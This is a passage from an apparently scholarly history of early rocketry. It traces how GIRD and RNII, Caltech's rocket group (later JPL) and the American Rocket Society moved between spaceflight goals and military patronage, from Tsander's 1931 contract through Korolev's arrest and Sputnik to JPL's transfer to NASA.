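He spent years trying to revive the society. He proposed an "interplanetary sub-section" within the Moscow branch of Osoaviakhim, a huge paramilitary society that ran gliding schools and trained machine-gunners, but without success. In December 1930 he advertised in a Moscow evening paper for people interested in interplanetary travel, and about 150 replied. He also won over Sergei Korolev, a 24-year-old glider designer at the same aircraft institute, who wanted to put a rocket engine in a plane. By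 September 1931 they had a group under Osoaviakhim, named the Group for the Study of Reaction Motion (GIRD), with no mention of space. Osoaviakhim had not taken up an interplanetary section but did accept a group working on engines, so the founders had probably narrowed their stated purpose before the Army noticed them.

### The contract of 18 November 1931

GIRD's first important document is a contract that Korolev arranged between Osoaviakhim and Tsander, headed "Socialist Agreement on Strengthening the Defense of the USSR". Tsander agreed to build the OR-2 engine for the RP-1 rocket plane for a fee of 1,000 roubles. He was to finish the calculations for the combustion chamber by 2 December, test the tanks by 1 January 1932 and have the engine flying by the end of that month.

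The terms that Winter quotes mention neither a weapon nor a spaceship. The heading may have been routine for Osoaviakhim, a defence society that also paid for sports gliders. Tsander saw the engine as a step towards a rocket testing station and then a spacecraft, while Osoaviakhim could see it as a way to make aeroplanes faster. Both were content while the work was still limited to a small engine.

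But the contract makes it harder to say that GIRD later betrayed its founding goal, because GIRD had committed itself less to spaceflight in writing than the VfR had. The VfR's registered statutes included spaceships. GIRD's interplanetary purpose appears in Tsander's advertisement and in what its members said to each other, but the contract that paid for its first project concerned defence and an aeroplane.

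The timetable was unrealistic, and Tsander's team finished the engine in December 1932, almost a year late. They first fired it on 18 March 1933. Tsander missed the test because his colleagues had sent him to a spa to recover from overwork. He caught typhus on the way and died on 28 March. The RP-1 made nine flights as a glider, some with the engine on board, but never flew under power.

### Tukhachevsky changes the sign

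GIRD's members worked in a damp former wine cellar, often after a day at another job, and some sold family valuables to pay for materials. They had no rich donor like Goddard's, and Tsander's earlier appeals to the government had failed. Members joked that the initials stood for "group of engineers working for nothing". GIRD also had branches in other cities, the largest in Leningrad, and perhaps 1,000 people were involved altogether.

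Tukhachevsky could give orders to the GDL but not to GIRD. According to Korolev's biographer Yaroslav Golovanov, whom Winter quotes, Tukhachevsky thought it improper to rob Osoaviakhim of a group it had only just set up. He planned to "change its sign", apparently meaning its nameplate, and to build a proper research centre on what was already there.

On 1 February 1932 Tukhachevsky called a conference at the Revolutionary Military Council, which ran the armed forces. Tsander noted in his diary that air force, artillery and chemical warfare commanders attended, along with Korolev and representatives of Osoaviakhim and the Leningrad branch. They discussed merging GIRD with the GDL. Tsander was in favour, and in April the heads of the Leningrad branch wrote to Tukhachevsky to repeat their approval. He granted the branch 15,000 roubles. In May he told the government that rockets could carry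 artillery shells of any power to any distance and take aircraft into the stratosphere.

The Red Army's Directorate of Military Inventions was paying part of GIRD's costs by August 1932. The Army also sent auditors, who found gaps in the accounts, and Korolev had to explain them. He had replaced the ailing Tsander as head of the group that May and had proved much better at raising money.

The merger took until the following autumn. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *History of the Rocket Research Institute, RNII*, the Revolutionary Military Council combined GIRD and the GDL into one state institute, the Reactive Scientific Research Institute (RNII), on 21 September 1933, and a second decree put it under the People's Commissariat of Heavy Industry on 31 October. Ivan Kleimenov, who had been running the GDL, became its director, with Korolev as his deputy. Siddiqi's *Challenge to Apollo* (2000)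 explains the transfer to the commissariat as a defeat for Tukhachevsky, because more senior military leaders saw little future in rockets and would not let him have the institute. But the commissariat was also responsible for arms production, as Harrison's *New postwar branches of defence industry (1)* (2000) points out, so RNII still had to serve the armed forces.

By September 1933 the state was choosing both the work and the director, so the takeover was complete. It was friendlier than what happened in Germany. The Red Army took in the enthusiasts as a group, gave them a former diesel engine plant on the edge of Moscow, and made Korolev the equivalent of a major general. Winter observes that the members lost their independence and that Soviet historians avoided the subject. Some members may not have felt this as a loss at first, since they had gained salaries and workshops.

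### The 09 rocket

GIRD flew its first rocket, the 09, on 17 August 1933, five weeks before the merger. Mikhail Tikhonravov's team had built it while the group was receiving Army money, but Winter counts it among the "strictly experimental" rockets. Nothing in his account of the flight indicates that the Army had ordered a weapon.

The 09 was 2.2 metres long. Liquid oxygen flowed into the combustion chamber under the pressure of its own vapour, so the team did not have to build a pump. There it mixed with petrol that had been thickened to a jelly with resin, and an aircraft spark plug lit the mixture. The engine gave about 52 kilograms of thrust. After two failed attempts earlier that week, the rocket rose slowly from the Nakhabino range outside Moscow and reached about 400 metres. Then hot gas burned through a flange, the escaping jet pushed the rocket sideways, and it tumbled to the ground.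 The VfR's best rockets had gone almost four times as high the year before.

After a year of Army funding, Korolev still wrote in GIRD's newsletter that "Soviet rockets must conquer space!" But the engine's next use was military. In May 1934, his team at RNII fitted it to a small winged missile, the 06/1, which flew about 100 metres. An engine of that kind could drive either a scientific rocket or a missile, so the team could put it to military use without abandoning its original purpose.

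### Stratosphere in, Moon out

Korolev lasted only a few months as deputy director. Kleimenov was not a rocket specialist and wanted solid-fuel artillery shells first, while Korolev wanted liquid-fuel engines and rocket planes. In January 1934 Korolev sent Kleimenov a harsh report on the institute's workshop and demanded that its managers be dismissed. Kleimenov responded by asking the Communist Party's Central Committee to dismiss Korolev. Korolev stayed at the institute as head of winged missiles, and Georgi Langemak, a solid-fuel expert from the GDL, became deputy director.

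The GDL's people dominated the institute, and some of them regarded the GIRD veterans as crackpots. After a reorganisation in May 1935, three of its four main sections worked on solid-fuel rockets or their launchers. Tukhachevsky was unhappy that RNII was neglecting liquid-oxygen rockets, and in August 1935 he backed a separate bureau for them within the Army's artillery directorate. That bureau designed a rocket solely for studying the upper atmosphere, but it was never launched. The GIRD veterans' difficulties at RNII came less from Tukhachevsky, who had sought them out, than from rival engineers and from military leaders who doubted the value of rockets.

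Kleimenov invited Tsiolkovsky to join RNII "as one of the three or four leading workers", and the institute made him an honorary member of its technical council. Tsiolkovsky was in his late seventies, hardly ever left his provincial town, and probably never saw one of the institute's rockets fly. His appointment resembles what Selznick called formal co-optation, because Kleimenov kept control of the work.

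Korolev himself now argued against talk of the Moon. In *Rocket Flight in the Stratosphere*, which a military press published in 1934, he told readers to concentrate on rocket planes rather than "as yet unsubstantiated fancies about lunar flights". A private letter from April 1935 suggests that he was protecting rocketry's reputation rather than dropping his goal. In it he asked the science writer Yakov Perelman to write more about engines and the stratosphere and less about other planets, because so much nonsense had appeared on interplanetary themes that "it is now hurting us badly". A journal had just told him that it avoided rocketry because the subject was all lunar fantasies. Korolev was trying to convince such people that rockets were useful for defence and science.

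The letter suggests that he was protecting the work, and his actions at the institute support this. At a conference in Leningrad in the spring of 1934 he called for instruments to study the upper atmosphere from rockets, and his book discussed sending people to high altitudes. In 1936 he proposed a rocket glider for two people in pressure suits, with a ceiling of 25 kilometres, and he meant to fly the first version, the RP-318, himself. Tikhonravov's team sent liquid-fuel rockets to about 3,000 metres in 1935 and again in 1937. The promise of spaceflight at Peenemünde had depended on a general's speech about peacetime, whereas RNII had people, designs and test firings directed at reaching higher altitudes, although nobody had set aside money for going beyond the stratosphere.

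Korolev nevertheless spent most of his time on weapons. His main missile, the 212, was meant to carry a 30-kilogram warhead 50 to 80 kilometres. The institute's solid-fuel side produced its most successful product, the truck-mounted rocket launcher that soldiers called the Katyusha. The Red Army first used it in July 1941. According to Harrison, when the war began the Soviet Union led the world in rocket artillery but trailed Germany in liquid-fuel rockets and rocket aircraft.

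### The fall of the protector

On 22 May 1937 the NKVD, the secret police, arrested Tukhachevsky on invented charges of conspiracy, and he was dead three weeks later. He no longer formally ran RNII, but he was widely known to have created it. Winter quotes Grigori Tokaty, a Soviet rocket scientist who later defected, as saying that anyone who had worked on a project Tukhachevsky approved now risked being called an "accomplice of a spy".

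The NKVD arrested Kleimenov on 2 November 1937 and Langemak within days. Under torture, Langemak named Glushko as a fellow conspirator. Both men were executed in January 1938. In February the institute's technical council met twice to denounce Glushko, and every colleague present but one joined in. Police arrested Glushko on 23 March. Korolev had said publicly that he could not believe in Glushko's guilt, and four senior engineers then signed a letter against Korolev. He was recovering from a head injury when the police arrested him on 27 June. The charges against him included destroying the RP-318, which was standing undamaged in the institute's hangar.

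A court sentenced Korolev to ten years, and in August 1939 he arrived at a gold mine in Kolyma, in the far north-east, where he lost half his teeth to scurvy. Of the 600 prisoners there when he arrived, 200 were alive when he left that December. He got out because two famous aviators and his mother had petitioned for a review, and the new head of the NKVD, Lavrentiy Beria, wanted to appear humane. The review still gave him another eight years. In September 1940 he was moved to a prison design bureau under Andrei Tupolev, his former teacher and a fellow prisoner, who had probably put him on a list of useful engineers.

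Korolev's quarrel with Kleimenov very likely saved his life, since the man who replaced him as deputy director was shot. Tukhachevsky's patronage made RNII an early target, but it does not fully explain who was arrested. An engineer with no link to him could also have died in those years, and the NKVD arrested Tupolev and much of the aircraft industry. Tikhonravov, who had worked at both GIRD and RNII, was left alone for reasons nobody has explained. Andrei Kostikov, an ambitious colleague who supplied the police with accusations, rose to become the institute's director.

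GIRD's members had no charter, trustees or outside ally to defend their purpose, and depended on the favour of one powerful man. While he was in power, he got them money and a workplace, and protected the liquid-fuel work that others wanted to drop. After his arrest, they could be executed for their association with him. The liquid-fuel programme shrank, and the RP-318 made its first powered flight in February 1940, with a different engine and pilot, while Korolev was in prison.

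### Who had to be persuaded about Sputnik

After the war Stalin set up a large institute to develop long-range missiles, and Korolev became a chief designer there. His early attempts to interest the leadership in a satellite failed. By 1948 Tikhonravov, now at a separate military institute, had shown that several existing rockets bundled together could reach orbital speed, according to RussianSpaceWeb. Both men had been in GIRD, and they were working on spaceflight again inside missile organisations.

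On 20 May 1954 the government ordered Korolev to build the R-7, an intercontinental missile to carry a nuclear warhead. Six days later he sent the government Tikhonravov's *A Report on an Artificial Earth Satellite* (1954) and asked permission to begin work on a satellite. The report's plans extended to piloted flights, orbital stations and missions to the Moon.

According to Siddiqi's *Korolev, Sputnik, and The International Geophysical Year*, Vyacheslav Malyshev, the minister responsible for missiles and nuclear weapons, took the request to the Soviet leader Georgi Malenkov. Malenkov approved only theoretical work, and Siddiqi assumes he was interested in military uses. The proposal then progressed slowly until 29 July 1955, when the White House announced that the United States would launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme due to start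 in July 1957.

Korolev used the announcement at two meetings on 30 August, the first with Vasily Ryabikov, who headed the commission that ran the arms industry. Alexander Mrykin, an artillery officer who bought missiles for the armed forces, objected that nobody should consider a satellite until the R-7 had finished its tests. The mathematician Mstislav Keldysh took Korolev's side, and Ryabikov agreed to a modest programme. Later that day Korolev asked the Academy of Sciences for a commission to run the programme, and got one with Keldysh as chairman. A government decree of 30 January 1956 approved a scientific satellite of 1,000 to 1,400 kilograms.

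The heavy satellite soon fell behind schedule. In tests, the R-7's engines also got nearly 2 per cent less push out of each kilogram of fuel than the designers had planned, which left the rocket unable to put the satellite into orbit. In January 1957 Korolev asked to launch two much simpler satellites first. He warned that the Americans had tried and failed to orbit a satellite the previous September. That launch had in fact been a missile test, but he seems to have believed what he said. The government approved his request within six weeks.

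The first three R-7s failed between May and July 1957, and some officials talked of cutting the programme back. The fourth flew successfully on 21 August, but the state commission in charge of the launches still would not agree to launch a satellite. At its next meeting Korolev proposed letting the Communist Party's leaders decide whether the country should be the first to launch one. None of the members wanted to be blamed if the Americans won, so they approved the launch.

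Sputnik, which weighed 83.6 kilograms, went into orbit on 4 October 1957 on a rocket that weighed more than 270 tonnes. The state had paid for nearly all of this to get a missile, and the satellite cost little extra. Siddiqi told Fordham University that the government "wasn't terribly interested" in launching one. Officials agreed in stages, for reasons that included possible military uses and the fear of coming second. At each stage, Korolev or Tikhonravov already had a proposal ready. How well Korolev fits Bainbridge's idea of a military detour depends partly on how different the missile work would have been without him.

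Nikita Khrushchev, by then the Soviet leader, recalled congratulating the engineers by telephone and going calmly to bed. *Pravda* made the launch its main story only after the Western reaction showed how valuable it was. Korolev's part remained secret, and when he wrote about space research in *Pravda* that December, he had to sign as "Professor K. Sergeyev".

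## The Caltech rocket group and the United States Army

The first American satellite, launched four months after Sputnik, came partly from an Army missile laboratory in Pasadena, California. The laboratory began in 1936 as an unpaid, spare-time project of a graduate student and two local rocket enthusiasts.

### A sounding rocket, with spaceflight behind it

The student was Frank Malina, at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), who at 12 had read Jules Verne's novel about a trip to the Moon. In a 1933 college essay, which he reprinted in a 1968 article for Caltech's magazine Engineering & Science, he discussed travel to other planets and thought a return journey would be practically impossible. John Parsons, a self-taught chemist, and Edward Forman, a mechanic, had been making powder rockets together. They came to Caltech for help with a liquid-fuel engine after newspapers reported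 a lecture there on rocket aircraft.

The Caltech group wanted to build a sounding rocket, which carries instruments higher than balloons can go. Malina (1986) recalled in *The Rocket Pioneers* that they decided no existing engine was good enough, and that designing the rest of the rocket was pointless until they had one that was. Their first programme therefore combined calculations about how an engine works and how high a sounding rocket might fly with bench experiments on liquid and solid fuels. Parsons and Forman found this too austere and went on firing small black-powder models for the next three years.

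The programme included neither weapons nor spaceships. Malina later said that space travel had been the real goal, but that the group stopped stressing it once they saw how inadequate the available engines were. So the founding goal, strictly read, was research in the upper atmosphere, a much easier goal than the VfR's large spacecraft.

Caltech gave the group a place to work and little else. Clark Millikan, who taught aeronautics there, advised Malina to forget rockets and take a job in the aircraft industry. Theodore von Kármán, the Hungarian-born head of the aeronautical laboratory, overruled him. He also let Parsons and Forman work on the project, although they were neither students nor staff. He had no money to give the group, so its members pooled their own and bought second-hand parts.

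Their first motor resembled one that the American Rocket Society had tried. On 31 October 1936 they set it up in the Arroyo Seco, a dry canyon on the edge of Pasadena. The oxygen hose caught fire and swung about on the ground, and everybody ran. By January the motor could run for 44 seconds. A laboratory assistant named Weld Arnold then offered $1,000 if he could join as photographer, and brought the first $100 in small notes wrapped in newspaper. Nobody found out where he got the money. Von Kármán let the group experiment on campus, but a leak left rust on much of the laboratory's equipment, and they had to move outside the building. Their next apparatus exploded and drove a piece of pressure gauge through the spot where Malina had been sitting. By then people on campus called them the "suicide squad".

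The university also influenced how the group worked. In *From Rockets to Spacecraft*, the laboratory's historian, Conway (2007), writes that von Kármán insisted on performance data and a theory of the engine, while Parsons and Forman just wanted to fire rockets into the sky. Dornberger had looked for such measurements at the Raketenflugplatz in 1932 and found hardly any. Collecting data and developing theory made the Caltech group good scientists, and also made them more useful to an army than the VfR had been.

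### Ten thousand dollars for take-off rockets

In October 1938 an officer from the U.S. Army's Ordnance Department told the group that rockets had little military future. The Army Air Corps was more interested. Its chief, General Henry Arnold, had visited Caltech that spring and wanted to know whether rockets could help heavily loaded aircraft take off from short runways.

He put the question to the National Academy of Sciences, which gave the group $1,000 in January 1939 for a study. Malina and his colleagues then asked for $100,000 for a year's research and got $10,000. In a memoir of the project, Malina (1969) repeats von Kármán's story that a senior officer asked von Kármán whether he honestly believed the Air Corps should spend even that much on rockets. Rockets had such a bad reputation that Malina and von Kármán replaced the word "rocket" with "jet", which is how the Jet Propulsion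 Laboratory later got its name.

The contract, which began on 1 July 1939, covered rocket engines that would shorten an aircraft's take-off, make it climb faster or briefly raise its speed. Malina wrote that the group's work towards high-altitude research and spaceflight "had to be deferred for several years". He had expected a war in Europe and, although otherwise a pacifist, was willing to work for the Army because he wanted to see fascism defeated. The money also mattered because the group was nearly destitute. Malina was losing heart, and Parsons and Forman had been taking jobs with an explosives company to support themselves. Now they could expect wages for rocket research.

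The Air Corps's requirements soon changed the engineering. Liquid oxygen was the best oxidiser, but the Air Corps thought it too difficult to transport and store, so the group turned to nitric acid. Petrol and nitric acid burned in pulses that sometimes blew up the engine. In February 1942 a Navy chemist mentioned to Malina that aniline ignites on contact with nitric acid. Malina thought of replacing the petrol altogether with aniline and telegraphed the idea to Pasadena. His colleagues had a working engine by the time he got home.

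Solid fuel was just as difficult, because most of the early charges exploded. Some people suspected that a charge could not, in principle, burn steadily from one end. In 1940 von Kármán and Malina showed mathematically that the process was stable, so the explosions had to come from mechanical faults such as cracks in the charge or hot gas leaking down its sides. The group worked on those faults, and in August 1941 a small plane fitted with their rockets took off in half its usual distance.

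Some of this research turned out to be useful for spaceflight. In its patent for self-igniting fuels, the group also suggested hydrazine with nitrogen dioxide, and Malina points out that the Apollo service module and lunar lander used basically that combination. Nobody was planning for this use in 1942. The group had talked openly to journalists before 1940, but secrecy rules kept it from publishing its results freely between 1940 and 1946, so it could not have told other spaceflight enthusiasts about the combination.

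In 1942 von Kármán, Malina, Parsons, Forman and two others founded Aerojet to manufacture the rockets. Parsons and Forman went to work there, leaving Malina as the only one of the rocket group's three founders still at the laboratory.

### From aircraft engines to missiles

The group itself helped propose the move into missiles. In the summer of 1943 the Air Forces sent von Kármán British intelligence reports about German rockets. An Air Forces liaison officer at Caltech suggested that Malina look into long-range missiles, and by November Malina and his colleague Hsue-shen Tsien had finished a study. They found that the engines they had could not carry a missile 100 miles, but could carry a much larger explosive load than the rockets American forces were using, and carry it farther. Von Kármán added a memorandum proposing a development programme.

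The Air Forces did not reply, but Army Ordnance wanted a larger programme than von Kármán had suggested. In June 1944 it authorised $1.6 million, 1,600 times what Weld Arnold had given seven years earlier, and by mid-1946 the total had reached $3.6 million. The contract called for a missile that could carry at least 1,000 pounds (450 kilograms) of explosive up to 150 miles (240 kilometres) and fly too fast for fighter aircraft to catch. The project became the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in the summer of 1944, and its staff grew from about 85 people in 1943 to around 400 in 1946.

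An article in Caltech's magazine, Engineering and Science, described the laboratory's main job as solving basic research problems so that the armed services could develop new equipment. Von Kármán and Malina thought a university should do engineering research and leave others to build prototypes to military specifications, but they made an exception because of the war. The Army's liaison officers at Caltech feared that the government would drop rocket research once the fighting ended, and hoped to make JPL a permanent centre for missiles.

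The Army now decided what most of the staff worked on and who could read the results, but Caltech still chose the laboratory's leaders. When von Kármán left for Washington in late 1944, Caltech made Malina acting director, and it later chose his successors from its own faculty. NASA's *William H. Pickering* (2023), a biography of a later director, describes the Army's supervision as minimal and the yearly renewal of the contract as almost a formality. By the definition used for the other groups, the takeover was incomplete, and it left JPL with much more freedom than Korolev had at RNII.

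Caltech's control was a weak safeguard for the founding goal, though, because Caltech was also earning money from the arrangement. It received a management fee of roughly 10 per cent of the contract. Malina told his interviewer, Terrall (1978), in *Frank J. Malina*, that he and Pickering had guessed that JPL had brought the university about $50 million to $60 million over the years. That figure includes the later NASA years, but income on that scale still gave Caltech a good reason to keep the laboratory, whether it was building missiles or sounding rockets.

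### The WAC Corporal and the Corporal

JPL named its missiles after Army ranks. The first, the Private, had a range of about 10 miles and no guidance. The next, the Corporal, was supposed to meet the Ordnance contract.

In late 1944 Malina spent several weeks in Europe studying rocket work there on the Army's behalf. While he was in a meeting near London, a V-2 landed close enough to shake the room. On his way home he stopped in Washington and asked Ordnance to let JPL build a sounding rocket. He said it would be a small test version of the Corporal, give the crews practice in launching, and perhaps lead to a guided anti-aircraft missile. The officers liked the idea at once, and the Army Signal Corps wanted the rocket for weather measurements.

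The WAC Corporal was a rocket about 5 metres tall and 30 centimetres across that burned aniline and nitric acid. It had no guidance system, so a solid-fuel booster accelerated it quickly enough that it drifted little from the vertical. On 11 October 1945, at White Sands in New Mexico, it rose to about 70 kilometres, more than twice as high as balloons could go.

Nine years after its first programme, the group had met its original aim almost exactly, with the Army's money. Malina said he felt personal fulfilment. He had got the money by describing the rocket as missile research, which it also was. NASA quotes Pickering, then in charge of JPL's electronics, calling the launches "a valuable preparation" for testing the Corporal missile. In this case Malina had postponed the goal in 1939, not abandoned it, and he returned to it as soon as he had the engines and a military justification.

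Malina then wanted to offer the WAC Corporal to scientists elsewhere. Conway reports that Caltech's trustees turned him down in 1945 and again in 1946, when Pickering supported him. Their refusal is striking because a university might be expected to protect a research goal. Aerojet eventually adapted the design into the Aerobee with Navy money, and scientists used the rocket to study cosmic rays and the upper atmosphere until the mid-1960s.

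Malina also resumed his theoretical work on spaceflight. He and Martin Summerfield, another JPL engineer, calculated that a rocket burning aniline and nitric acid would have to weigh about 1,360 tonnes to send a 4.5-kilogram payload out of the Earth's gravity. In January 1946 he presented the results to an Army board under General Joseph Stilwell, which showed little interest. Summerfield suggested putting a WAC Corporal on top of a captured V-2, and in February 1949 one of these two-stage rockets reached 244 miles (393 kilometres).

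The larger Corporal was still an unreliable research vehicle. One failed to climb, tipped over and skidded through the desert scrub under power until it blew up, which earned it the name "rabbit killer". In mid-1949 Colonel Toftoy of Army Ordnance asked Louis Dunn, Malina's successor, whether JPL could turn the Corporal into a weapon that ordinary soldiers could fire. That September Dunn and Pickering met two officers in a small office at the Pentagon. "We said we could do it, and Toftoy said, 'Go ahead'," recalled Pickering, although neither he nor Dunn had any experience of developing a product for industry to manufacture.

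Pickering knew that the Army meant the Corporal to carry an atomic bomb. He told his biographer that this was unpleasant to think about in detail, but that solving the technical problems was very satisfying. He said that worrying about the bomb was up to the people who planned how to use the missile. He could not remember any discussion of moral questions at JPL.

This was the drawback of Army support, and JPL accepted it gradually. The group agreed first to help aircraft take off, then to study missiles, then to build a research missile. By 1949 it had a missile and a staff, and its main customer was asking for a weapon. Selznick's account of commitments, in which each concession narrows the next choice, fits JPL better than the German or Soviet groups because the Army never had to force anyone.

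The Corporal was not a very good weapon. JPL's crews fired 56 factory-built missiles in the first year of testing, which began in August 1952, and only 43 per cent of the firings succeeded. Each missile needed eight trucks of equipment, so a battalion on the road stretched for miles. The Army nevertheless sent nine battalions to Europe, and in 1954 it gave JPL a contract for a solid-fuel successor, the Sergeant.

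### Malina leaves

Malina had left before any of this. In 1937 he had joined a Communist discussion group, which broke up after the Soviet Union signed its pact with Germany in 1939. He denied ever being a party member, and Conway says how involved he was has never been clear. In early 1946 the FBI raided his house while he was away at a conference, though it had no evidence of any political activity after 1939.

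Malina gave other reasons for leaving. He told Terrall that he was spending more and more time in meetings with the armed services, "planning the next war", and would break into cold sweats at the thought of using his rockets to bombard people. He was also tired, and he disliked being an administrator. In the summer of 1946, while in Europe on another mission for the Army, he went to a planning meeting in London for UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, and decided he wanted to work for it. He left JPL that Christmas on two years' leave and never came back.

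It is hard to say how much the FBI influenced Malina's decision to leave. He gave his account more than thirty years later, and had reason to prefer a story about conscience to one about being under suspicion. But he had planned to return. Caltech did not want him to go, and an Army general telephoned him just before he sailed to ask him to change his mind, so investigators had evidently not yet made it impossible for him to stay. His unease about weapons also fits his stated reason for accepting military work, which was to defeat fascism. That reason no longer applied after 1945.

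Malina's departure had no visible effect on JPL's work. Dunn was quite happy making weapons, according to Conway, and left in 1954 to run a programme for the Atlas intercontinental missile. Malina had kept his shares in Aerojet, which had grown through military contracts, and they made him financially independent in 1953. He then took up art full time.

### From the Army to NASA

Pickering became JPL's director in 1954. As a student he had sent cosmic-ray detectors up on balloons, and he belonged to an informal panel of scientists who had put instruments on captured V-2s. He and Caltech's president, Lee DuBridge, wanted JPL to stop working on weapons. Secrecy kept the faculty away from the laboratory, and most of its work was development, which did not lead to new discoveries. But they had no other patron, and JPL went ahead with the Sergeant missile.

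That year JPL and the Army's missile team in Huntsville, Alabama, now led by Wernher von Braun, began pressing for a small satellite. In August 1955 a government committee chose the Navy's Vanguard project instead, because it promised better science. JPL and Huntsville then used much the same rocket to test heat shields for missile warheads. On its first flight, on 20 September 1956, the rocket carried a dummy payload. General John Medaris, the Army's commander at Huntsville, had filled the payload with sand, on orders from his superiors, so that it could not reach orbit by accident. Korolev took this launch for a failed American attempt to orbit a satellite.

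After Sputnik, President Eisenhower let the Army prepare a rocket in case Vanguard failed. Pickering persuaded Medaris to give JPL the upper stages, the satellite and the tracking, which von Braun's group had wanted for themselves. The work took 84 days. Explorer 1 reached orbit on 31 January 1958 carrying a cosmic-ray detector, and data from it and a later Explorer revealed belts of radiation around the Earth.

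The law that created NASA, the civilian space agency, in July 1958 left JPL with the Army. NASA's first administrator, Keith Glennan, wanted both JPL and von Braun's team. Time reported that when Glennan told the Army Secretary, Wilber Brucker, at the Pentagon that he meant to take them, Brucker protested to the Deputy Secretary of Defense and Medaris flew to Washington to fight the plan. The Army expected that losing them would leave military space work to the Air Force. Eisenhower ordered JPL's transfer on 3 December 1958, and von Braun's team followed in July 1960.

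Eisenhower therefore made the decision, but Caltech was eager for it. Pickering had written to the President's science adviser that JPL should become the national space laboratory, and that otherwise the military might take over and leave NASA with only supporting research. He also doubted that a fairly small non-profit laboratory could compete with the big aircraft companies that were starting to build rockets. JPL agreed to finish the Sergeant missile and limited research for the Army, then took on no more missiles. It also stopped building rockets, which Malina, Parsons and Forman had started it to do, and concentrated on spacecraft.

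The university contract is a weak explanation for this return to exploration. Caltech had held such a contract since 1939, and JPL had done mostly military work under it. Two of the directors Caltech chose wanted to do science, but Dunn did not, and the trustees had refused to share the WAC Corporal. The contract did keep JPL together as a civilian organisation with an interested faculty nearby, so JPL was easier to move to another agency than an arsenal staffed by soldiers would have been.

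Sputnik explains the timing of JPL's move into space. JPL and von Braun's team had built most of a satellite launcher by 1956 but were under orders not to use it. Sixteen months later, after the White House had changed its mind about space, a very similar rocket put Explorer 1 into orbit. The engineers' views had stayed the same. Sputnik alone might have led only to an Army space programme, with satellites as a sideline to missiles. The change of patron best explains why exploration lasted, because the Army had paid JPL to build weapons while NASA paid it to explore, although there would probably have been no such patron in 1958 without Sputnik.

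NASA turned out to be a more demanding patron than the Army. Homer Newell, who managed space science at NASA, describes the quarrels in *Jet Propulsion Laboratory*. JPL's contract required both sides to agree on its projects. Pickering took this as a right to negotiate, but NASA's managers expected to give instructions. In January 1959 he told them that JPL would like to work that year only on things that contributed to deep space probes. He wanted to go straight to the planets, where he thought the United States could still get ahead of the Soviet Union. That December NASA confirmed JPL's responsibility for missions to the Moon and planets, but told it to start with the Moon.

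## The American and British societies that no army took over

The American Interplanetary Society and the British Interplanetary Society never had a dominant patron, and no army absorbed them or shut them down, so any change in their goals needs another explanation. By 1959 the American society had changed its name, grown to about 21,000 members, and become a professional body for rocket engineers. The British society was much smaller, had apparently never launched a rocket, and still promoted travel to other planets.

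### A change of name

Eleven men and one woman founded the American society on 4 April 1930, in the New York apartment of the reporter Edward Pendray and his wife Lee Gregory, a newspaper columnist. Most of them wrote science fiction or worked for Hugo Gernsback, including the first president, David Lasser, who edited Gernsback's magazine. Their stated purpose was the "promotion of interest in and experimentation toward interplanetary expeditions and travel". Pendray remembered thinking that a few public meetings and newspaper articles would win enough support, and that engineers would come forward once somebody told them about rockets.

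The founders were good at publicity. In January 1931 about 2,000 people came to a museum hall with 1,000 seats to see an edited version of *Woman in the Moon*, and the society had to repeat the programme. No publisher wanted Lasser's *The Conquest of Space*, the first book in English on spaceflight, so that year Lasser, Pendray and another member spent about $12,000 to print it. Its readers included James Wyld, who later designed the society's best engine, and Arthur C. Clarke, then a teenager in Somerset.

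In the spring of 1931 the Pendrays visited the Raketenflugplatz in Berlin and watched a liquid-fuel engine fire. The society's founders had already included experiments in their aims, so the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), into which the society later merged, overstates the change when it says this trip shifted the society's purpose from promoting space travel to building rockets.

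The name change in April 1934 mattered more. Members voted to become the American Rocket Society because they felt many people were "repelled by the present name". They insisted they had not abandoned the interplanetary idea, but the society said little about it afterwards. A year later, Korolev gave much the same reason for wanting less talk of other planets.

That October a member of the British society proposed changing its name, as the Americans had. Philip Cleator, the society's president, refused because he thought people everywhere would see a new name as "an admission of doubt". His council backed him.

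The Americans had no military customer in 1934, so military money cannot explain this first step away from the founding goal. They wanted to be respectable, and their membership was changing. Lasser had left the presidency in 1932 to organise trade unions, and according to AIAA, scientists and engineers had replaced most of the science fiction crowd by the time the society changed its name.

### From kitchen parts to Navy engines

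The society's first rocket cost $49.40, including the test stand. Hugh Pierce, who sold subway tickets, built it in a Bronx basement. A cocktail shaker served as the engine's cooling jacket, and Lee Gregory sewed the parachute. On 12 November 1932, on a New Jersey farm, the engine produced about 27 kilograms of thrust for 20 to 30 seconds, but the test left the rocket unfit to fly. Members built another from its parts, and on 14 May 1933 it rose 76 metres from a beach on Staten Island before its oxygen tank burst. A third design reached 116 metres in September 1934. The society could not afford to fly another liquid-fuel rocket and never did.

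Members clamped engines to a stand and measured them, which was cheaper than launching rockets and taught them more, though in October 1935 a fragment from one test broke a bystander's elbow. Most of the engines burned out within seconds, so Wyld cooled his with its own fuel, as Nebel's group had done for the Magdeburg project. When he tested it on 10 December 1938, it gave 41 kilograms of thrust for about 13 seconds and was almost cool to the touch afterwards. Goddard had tried and dropped the same idea in 1923. According to Air & Space's *Jimmy Wyld, the Young Genius Who Jump-Started the U.S. Rocket Business*, the society's members knew nothing of the earlier efforts, most of which were secret.

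The society would have welcomed a patron. In 1934 Pendray drew up a five-year plan for weather rockets and hoped to get $100,000 from several institutions, including the Smithsonian and the Weather Bureau. Alexander Klemin, a friendly professor of aeronautics, told him that no foundation would pay so much for salaries and so little for materials. Nothing came of the plan or of a second attempt in 1938.

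Military money came through a company instead. On 18 December 1941, eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Wyld, Pierce, John Shesta and Lovell Lawrence founded Reaction Motors to sell Wyld's engine for the war effort. They needed a company because the government would not sign contracts with individuals. The Navy, their first and main customer, wanted rockets to help heavily loaded seaplanes take off. The Air Corps had wanted similar rockets from the Caltech group. The Navy did not end up using Reaction Motors' rockets for this purpose.

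The company later built engines for both military use and exploration. Its engines powered the X-1, the first aircraft to fly faster than sound, and the Viking research rocket, which took some of the first photographs of Earth from space. It also made engines for the Navy's Bullpup missile and for the Surveyor craft that landed on the Moon, according to Invention & Technology's *Reaction Motors, Inc*. Three of the company's four founders had built the society's rockets or engines, so the Navy, like the German Army, got the people it needed without taking over the society. But these engineers had started their own company, and the society was free to continue without them.

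### Whether the employers changed the goal

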